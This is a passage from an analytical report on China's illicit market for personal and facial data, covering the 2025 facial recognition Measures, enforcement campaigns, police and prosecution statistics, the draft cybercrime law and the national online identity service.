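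Two of the 2025 rules directly affect the supply of stolen facial data. An organisation that uses facial recognition must store facial information on the recognition device and may not send it over the internet, unless the person gives separate consent or another law allows it. It also may not make a face scan the only way to verify identity if another method would serve the same purpose, and it must offer people who refuse a scan a reasonable and convenient alternative.

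The storage rule probably changes less than it seems to, because many apps compare faces on a remote server and can ask for separate consent to do so. The right to an alternative may do more to prevent leaks, because companies don't need to collect facial data from people who choose the alternative.

Once an organisation stores facial data on 100,000 people, it has 30 working days to file with the provincial internet regulator. The filing covers the number of faces, the purpose, the security measures and the risk assessment. Organisations that passed that threshold before the 2025 rules took effect had until 14 July 2025 to file, according to Bird & Bird's *China Data Protection and Cybersecurity*. Regulators therefore learn which organisations hold the most facial data, though those below the threshold don't have to file.

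The Measures don't apply to facial recognition research or algorithm training within mainland China, though the PIPL still does. Other laws and national rules can override the limits on storage and on compulsory face checks. The Measures also apply only to the use of facial recognition technology, so they don't cover a studio that just photographs recruits holding their identity cards, as the Shenyang gang did. They don't set a standard for detecting synthetic video either, which falls under the separate national standards on remote face recognition.

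The police and the internet regulator share responsibility for inspections. The Measures set no fines of their own and rely on the PIPL and other laws, including criminal law, for penalties. Article 253-1 of the Criminal Law applies only to conduct that violates "relevant state provisions". Under the 2017 interpretation, these include ministry-level rules, so collecting enough faces in breach of the Measures could support a charge of illegal acquisition.

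### How the rules work together in practice

On 2 April 2026 the CAC, the industry ministry and the police ministry announced a joint seven-part campaign, which Sabio (2026) translates in *Announcement by the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission*. In the parts on education, health care and finance, inspectors are to look for institutions that make face scans the only check when another method would work. This applies the Measures' rule on alternatives to three sectors that hold a great deal of sensitive data.

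The seventh part covers crimes involving the leaking, resale and use of personal data in public services, lending, health care, education and travel, and singles out insiders for strict punishment. A hospital might therefore face an inspection of its face scans while police investigate an employee for selling its patient lists.

The 2025 campaign had a different emphasis. Bird & Bird list facial recognition in public places among its main targets, along with apps, smart devices and related crimes.

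The ministry's yearly Network Protection campaign enforces the same duties. On 17 September 2026 the ministry reported that police had publicly named 652 apps for collecting personal information illegally and handled 38,000 administrative cases so far that year (Li Minghui, 2026, *今年以来累计侦办网络违法犯罪案件3.6万余起*). Those cases cover failures of network security and data security as well as personal information protection, so they could include a company that left a server unpatched but holds no facial data. There is no separate figure for facial recognition. Police also made more than 7,900 security checks and had 38,000 hazards and flaws corrected.

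### What changed in 2026

The revised Public Security Administration Punishments Law, in force since 1 January 2026, lets police punish sellers who fall below the criminal threshold, such as someone who sells 600 ordinary photographs. Under Article 56, police can detain anyone who illegally sells, provides or obtains personal information. The detention lasts 10 to 15 days, or up to five days in minor cases.

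Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law took effect on the same day. The legislature had adopted them on 28 October 2025. According to Bird & Bird, the amendments align the law's personal information rules with the Civil Code and the PIPL, clarify network operators' liability and add provisions on AI. They also raise the maximum fine for the most serious network security failures to 10 million yuan.

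The draft cybercrime law is still a proposal. It has been on the legislative agenda since 2021, according to CMS's *China releases draft law on preventing cybercrime for public comment* (2026). The ministry published it on 31 January 2026 and took comments until 2 March, and Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026) lists those comments as still under review. According to People's Daily, the bill was not among those announced on 21 August for the next session of the legislature's standing committee.

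If the law passes, it will give police more ways to act against the account trade without counting stolen records. The Ministry of Public Security proposes to ban illegally selling or renting out online accounts, holding large numbers of other people's accounts without good reason, and providing technical help to unblock accounts that platforms have lawfully banned. The three men in Rugao sold a service much like the last of these. Offenders would pay up to ten times their illegal income, or up to 200,000 yuan if they had earned less than 20,000, and could be detained for up to 15 days.

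Article 22 separately bans the illegal handling of personal data. The seller who earned 4,000 yuan could be fined up to 500,000 yuan under the related penalty, whichever group the faces belonged to.

The draft would also make telecoms, financial and internet companies verify their users repeatedly, and more often in places and periods with a lot of cybercrime. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) criticises the stricter real-name rules as part of a bill that would entrench surveillance and threaten human rights. If companies repeat the checks by scanning faces, more organisations will also handle more facial data, which the 2025 Measures are meant to limit. The draft allows companies to use the national online identity service instead, so they would need to collect less facial data.

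## Do the campaigns reduce the trade?

Police now solve roughly half as many personal data cases a year as they did between 2021 and 2023, and prosecutors charge about a third fewer people. The campaigns may have shrunk the trade, but sellers may also have become harder to catch. The official totals also don't always count the same thing, and nobody has published an independent measure of the market that would show whether it has shrunk.

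### The police figures

The ministry releases totals for irregular periods, so the table combines several announcements.

| Period | Cases | Implied cases per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 3,100 | 3,100 |
| 2020 to 10 August 2023 | 36,000 (64,000 suspects) | About 12,600 from 2021 onwards |
| 2024 | 7,000+ | 7,000+ |
| 2020 to 2024 | 40,000+ | 8,000+ |
| 2025 | No total found | – |
| 2026, to 17 September | 4,100+ | About 5,800 |

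The 2020 total comes from the official account of that year's campaign, and Global Times reported the 36,000 cases. *Tough action taken against data theft* (Wang, 2025) gives the total for 2024, and Xinhua gives the total for all five years. The latest figure comes from the Ministry of Public Security's review of the 2026 Clean Net campaign. At a press conference on 8 January 2026, the ministry mentioned its work against data crime in 2025 but gave no count.

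Excluding the 3,100 cases of 2020, police solved 32,900 cases in the roughly 2.6 years to August 2023, or about 12,600 a year. In 2026 they solved 4,100 in 260 days, a pace of about 5,800 a year, which is 54 per cent lower.

These totals may be based on different definitions. The number of cases quadrupled after 2020, but the number of people prosecuted rose by only about 60 per cent in 2021. The 2020 total covers criminal cases from one campaign, and the later total may include cases police solved outside that campaign. If so, the true figure for 2020 was higher and the rate for the following years lower. If all 36,000 cases are spread evenly from January 2020, the average is 10,000 a year and the fall to 2026 is 42 per cent.

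The five-year total of "more than 40,000" cases also seems low. The 36,000 cases up to August 2023 and the 7,000 in 2024 add up to 43,000, without the last months of 2023. At the earlier pace, those months would have added 4,900 cases, for a total of about 48,000. A ministry keen to show results would probably not round that down to 40,000. Either cases dropped abruptly in the autumn of 2023 or the five-year total leaves some out. Xinhua attributes the total to "specified campaigns", which may exclude ordinary police work.

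### Prosecutions

Prosecutors count people as well as cases, and their figures are a useful check on the police totals.

| Period | People prosecuted for personal data crimes |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,000+ |
| 2021 | 9,800+ |
| 2022 | 9,300+ |
| First half of 2024 | 3,136 |
| 2025 | 6,142 |
| First half of 2026 | 2,641 |

The first three figures come from the Supreme People's Procuratorate's *依法严惩侵犯公民个人信息犯罪 2022年检察机关起诉9300余人* (2023), the 2024 figure from Global Times, and the 2026 figure from China Daily's *China's procuratorates intensify cyberspace governance* (2026). Prosecutors had charged over 5,400 people by the end of November 2025, according to China Daily. The full-year total was 6,142, according to the procuratorate's work report of March 2026, 37 per cent below the 2021 figure but slightly above the one for 2020.

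The decline seems to have continued into 2026, when prosecutors charged 16 per cent fewer people in the first half of the year than in the same period of 2024. Doubling the first-half count for 2026 would probably underestimate the full-year total, because in 2025 prosecutors charged more people per month in the last quarter than earlier that year.

Some published figures are much narrower. MLex's *Chinese prosecutors charged 2,458 individuals for Internet privacy crimes in 2024* (2025) covers only internet-related offences, which is why its total for the whole of 2024 is lower than the general total for half the year. Comparing 2,458 with the 6,142 of 2025 would misleadingly suggest that prosecutions had risen by 150 per cent. The 2025 figure may also be slightly too broad to compare with earlier years, since Cheng (2026), in *最高检:严惩跨境电诈 批捕缅北集中遣返涉诈人员4.8万人*, describes it as covering data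 crimes and associated offences.

### Is there less crime?

Recorded crime of all kinds has fallen in China. Police cases dropped by 25.7 per cent in 2024 (Cao, 2025, *Criminal cases in China in 2024 down 25.7% year-on-year*) and by another 12.8 per cent in 2025 (Yang, 2026, *Nation's crime rate touched record low last year*), a total fall of 35 per cent in two years. Tong Jianming, the executive deputy head of the top procuratorate, told Cheng's broadcaster that the drop in prosecutions directly reflects better crime control and public order.

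However, the general decline in prosecutions can't explain all of the fall in data-crime prosecutions. According to the procuratorate's work report, the number of people prosecuted for all crimes fell from about 1.75 million in 2021 to 1.40 million in 2025, or 20 per cent. Prosecutions for data crimes fell by 37 per cent over the same period. The difference is larger when measured from 2022, when there were unusually few prosecutions overall. Since then, prosecutions for all crimes have fallen by 2 or 3 per cent, and those for data crimes by 34 per cent.

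Demand for stolen data may have shrunk, since fraud gangs are among the main buyers and many of their members are now in custody. Cheng reports that since 2023 prosecutors have approved the arrest of 48,000 people sent back from northern Myanmar, and Yang reports that over 7,600 fraud suspects have been returned from the Myawaddy area. If so, the wider campaign against fraud would be at least partly responsible for any decline in data sales.

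But victims of data theft often have nothing to report. A student surnamed Li signed up on an education platform to download exam papers and immediately began getting sales calls. Li still doesn't know who obtained the information, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens privacy protection as infringement cases revealed* (2026). Thefts like this appear in the statistics only if police happen to find the seller.

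### Are police doing less?

There is no published figure for how many officers or hours police assign to data crime. The 4,100 data cases make up about 11 per cent of the 36,000 cases in the 2026 Clean Net campaign, while police solved more than 11,000 cases of online rumours. A shift in police priorities from data crime to rumours might explain part of the fall, but this is a guess without a similar breakdown for 2021 or 2022.

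Prosecution figures give little support to another possibility, that police are working on fewer but larger cases. Prosecutors charged over 4,400 people in more than 2,100 cases in the first three quarters of 2025, or about 2.1 per case, according to China Daily's *Prosecutors target data crimes driven by black market* (2025). For internet-related data cases between June 2023 and June 2024, China Daily gives 3,768 people in 1,772 cases, which is also about 2.1 per case. The ministry does describe its current approach as attacking the whole chain, and some recent cases are large. In Wenzhou, for example, prosecutors charged 21 people over data from an e-commerce platform and a delivery company.

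Since January 2026, police have been able to detain small sellers without opening a criminal case, which may have lowered the latest count but can't explain the lower numbers in 2024 and 2025.

### Counting and concealment

New guidance can change crime statistics quickly. In 2025 the procuratorate, the top court and the police ministry issued joint guidance on assisting online crime, an offence that includes lending a bank account to fraudsters. Prosecutions for the offence fell by 61.7 per cent that year, and it seems unlikely that so many offenders stopped. There is no sign of a comparable change for data crimes, and the thresholds for a conviction have been the same since 2017. Differences in counting are therefore a good explanation for the strange police totals, but they are unlikely to explain the fall in prosecutions for data crimes.

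Better concealment is a more plausible explanation for the fall in prosecutions. The procuratorate wrote in 2023 that sellers increasingly supplied data to order and that their methods were better hidden and harder to investigate. Prosecutions were still close to their peak then, so concealment can explain the fall only if it has improved since. By October 2025 prosecutors were describing gangs that tracked what buyers wanted and prepared data to match. One group allegedly broke into parking systems and hid GPS trackers on cars to sell drivers' routes.

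The doxing case in which Lin and Wang acquired over 900 million records also involved this kind of trade. According to the top procuratorate, the defendants bought data through encrypted messaging services and took payment in virtual currency. They put 170 million sets of data on a searchable website, which had more than 100,000 visits, and used it about 1,300 times to supply information. Police and prosecutors may count this as a handful of cases, although it involved far more data than thousands of ordinary ones. The number of cases can therefore fall while the amount of data for sale rises.

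### Evidence from outside the police

Prices would help show whether the trade has shrunk or is just better hidden. If police had cut the supply of a product such as identity photos while demand stayed the same, its price should have risen. But the published prices, such as 5 to 10 yuan per record in Jiaozhou, are single observations of different goods, and nobody seems to have tracked the price of one product over several years.

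A Chinese news report from January 2024 put the illegal data market at over 150 billion yuan, but SpyCloud, an American security company that cites the report, couldn't find the original source of this or similar estimates. The nine cases of August 2026 with a published sum average 2.6 million yuan. Even if all 5,800 cases a year were that large, they would total only about 15 billion yuan. Either police reach a small part of the market or the estimate is inflated, perhaps because it includes other kinds of online crime.

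Recorded Future (2022), another security company, studied advertisements and posts on Chinese-language dark web markets and Telegram. It concluded that new laws giving the state more control had "inversely affected cybercrime", which presumably means the laws reduced it. The study dates from December 2022, so it doesn't cover the years in which the official numbers fell.

Zhang (2026) writes in *How Chinese police infiltrated and monitored the dark web* that most research on the dark web deals with material in English. Zhang describes an exception, a model from the Criminal Investigation Police University of China for translating and assessing Chinese content.

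### Sellers and servers abroad

Chinese police can't seize a server in another country or compel a foreign messaging service to identify its users, which made the Jiaozhou investigation harder. A gang in Yancheng, Jiangsu province, that stole vehicle records from parking systems also sold them through foreign platforms. SpyCloud found that Telegram had helped sellers in China evade surveillance.

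Many of the people who use these platforms nevertheless live in China. Foreign services make them harder to find, but police can still catch them. Prosecutors charged 16 suspects in Yancheng, and Lin and Wang went to prison even though they had traded through encrypted channels. It is less clear how often police catch sellers who live abroad. The mass returns from Myanmar and the police missions to Thailand and Cambodia that Yang describes involved fraud suspects, and there is no comparable figure for data brokers.

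### Real-name rules and the demand for accounts

Real-name rules create the demand for verified accounts by requiring platforms to tie accounts to legal identities. They make every Chinese adult's identity worth selling or stealing, even if that person has never used the platform in question. Between 2020 and August 2023, police seized more than 30 million illegal SIM cards and 300 million illegal internet accounts, or more than one account for every five people in the country.

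Without the rules, though, fraudsters would have an even easier time, because they could open as many accounts as they liked for free. Buying accounts costs them money and leaves traces for investigators, as in the Linxia case.

The price of an account deters some crimes more than others. Someone who advertises gambling sites needs thousands of accounts and earns little from each, so a price of 30 yuan matters, but it hardly matters to a fraudster who poses as a relative. In Jinan, a man surnamed Feng received a message from what looked like a relative's Douyin account, had a seven-second video call with the supposed relative on QQ and transferred 300,000 yuan, according to Hunan Today. Real-name rules probably do more against spam than against the frauds that cost victims most, and in both cases a market for other people's identities remains.

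### Leaks from public bodies

Government offices hold data that people can't refuse to give, and some of it ends up for sale. One of the ministry's ten cases of September 2026 came from Chengdu, where two people surnamed He and Ye allegedly used their jobs to steal property ownership records. Middlemen resold these to estate agents and decorating firms, and police took measures against 14 suspects. The ministry describes He and Ye only as staff in the real estate sector, without naming a public office. The records may well have come from one, since property registration is a government function in China.

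In a case from Shanghai's Minhang district, doctors and ambulance workers sold over 800 sets of data about people who had died to funeral businesses between July 2021 and March 2025. The data included the cause of death and relatives' contact details. Some of the data came from the city's disease control system, where hospital doctors could use shared keys to read death reports from all over Shanghai. After prosecutors intervened, the district health commission penalised the hospital, suspended doctors from practice and had unnecessary data removed from ambulance screens. The published penalties were all administrative.

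The police may have suffered a far larger leak. In mid-2022 an anonymous seller on a hacking forum offered records that the seller said covered a billion people and came from a Shanghai police database. Journalists phoned people listed in a sample of the records and found that some of the entries were genuine. The authorities did not publicly confirm where the data came from.

Other leaks come from officials who sell access. In The CyberWire's *Research Saturday 1.11.25* (2025), Kyla Cardona and Aurora Johnson of SpyCloud report finding that Chinese data sellers rely on lasting access to a source, often through an insider, much more than Russian or English-speaking criminals do. In TechNadu's *Facing Hardened Defenses vs Easy Incentives*, Johnson argues that the Chinese state makes this easy by collecting so much data and keeping it in central systems. SpyCloud sells protection against stolen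 data and sponsored the CyberWire programme, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Still, the shared keys in Minhang illustrate Johnson's argument well.

### The police as guardians of privacy

Critics also object to putting the police in charge of protecting personal data. The ministry that investigates data theft also runs some of the country's largest databases on citizens, and Human Rights Watch expects the ministry's draft cybercrime law to extend surveillance further. If the police lose data, no outside body is likely to investigate them with much independence. Under Article 68 of the PIPL, when a state body neglects its duties, its superior or a regulator orders it to correct the problem, and the staff responsible face disciplinary action. The large fines in Article 66 are aimed at companies.

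The ministry can cite the arrest of more than 2,300 insiders between 2020 and August 2023, though they were only 3.6 per cent of the suspects in data cases over that period. A low share isn't necessarily a failure, since one insider can supply many resellers. The sectors that Global Times lists are mostly commercial, apart from hospitals, and there is no separate number for civil servants or police officers, so the figure addresses complaints about companies better than complaints about the state.

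The ministry has also tested face recognition and liveness checks in widely used apps, which is useful work that outsiders would struggle to do on the same scale. But its 2023 announcement didn't give the number of apps, the failure rate or the results of any second test. The Jiaozhou gang later got more than 80,000 accounts past such checks, so at least some platforms remained vulnerable, perhaps because the tools for making fake videos had improved.

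The ministry's most ambitious response is the national online identity service, whose rules took effect on 15 July 2025. People who choose to use it prove their identity once to a state system, with an identity document and a face scan. They receive a network number and a digital credential, which they can use to verify themselves on other platforms. The service confirms to the platform that the person is real, and the platform normally may not also demand their name and identity number. Supporters argue that companies will then hold less personal data, so hackers and dishonest employees will have less to steal.

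When the government published the draft in 2024, Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, objected that such a system could let the state watch what everyone does online. Under ordinary real-name registration, each platform holds records on its own users. A central service could in principle show which platforms a person verifies with, and the police ministry is one of the authorities in charge of the service. Johnson's argument about insiders, though not directed at this service, also applies because a central system with weak access controls would be worth more to a corrupt employee than any single company's records.

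How much the service reduces leaks will depend on how many people use it and whether companies delete the identity data they already have. Shops will still need delivery addresses, and hospitals medical records. The service also can't detect whether someone like the day labourers in Cixi understands what the face scan is for, and a gang that tricks such a person into enrolling might gain a credential that many platforms accept.
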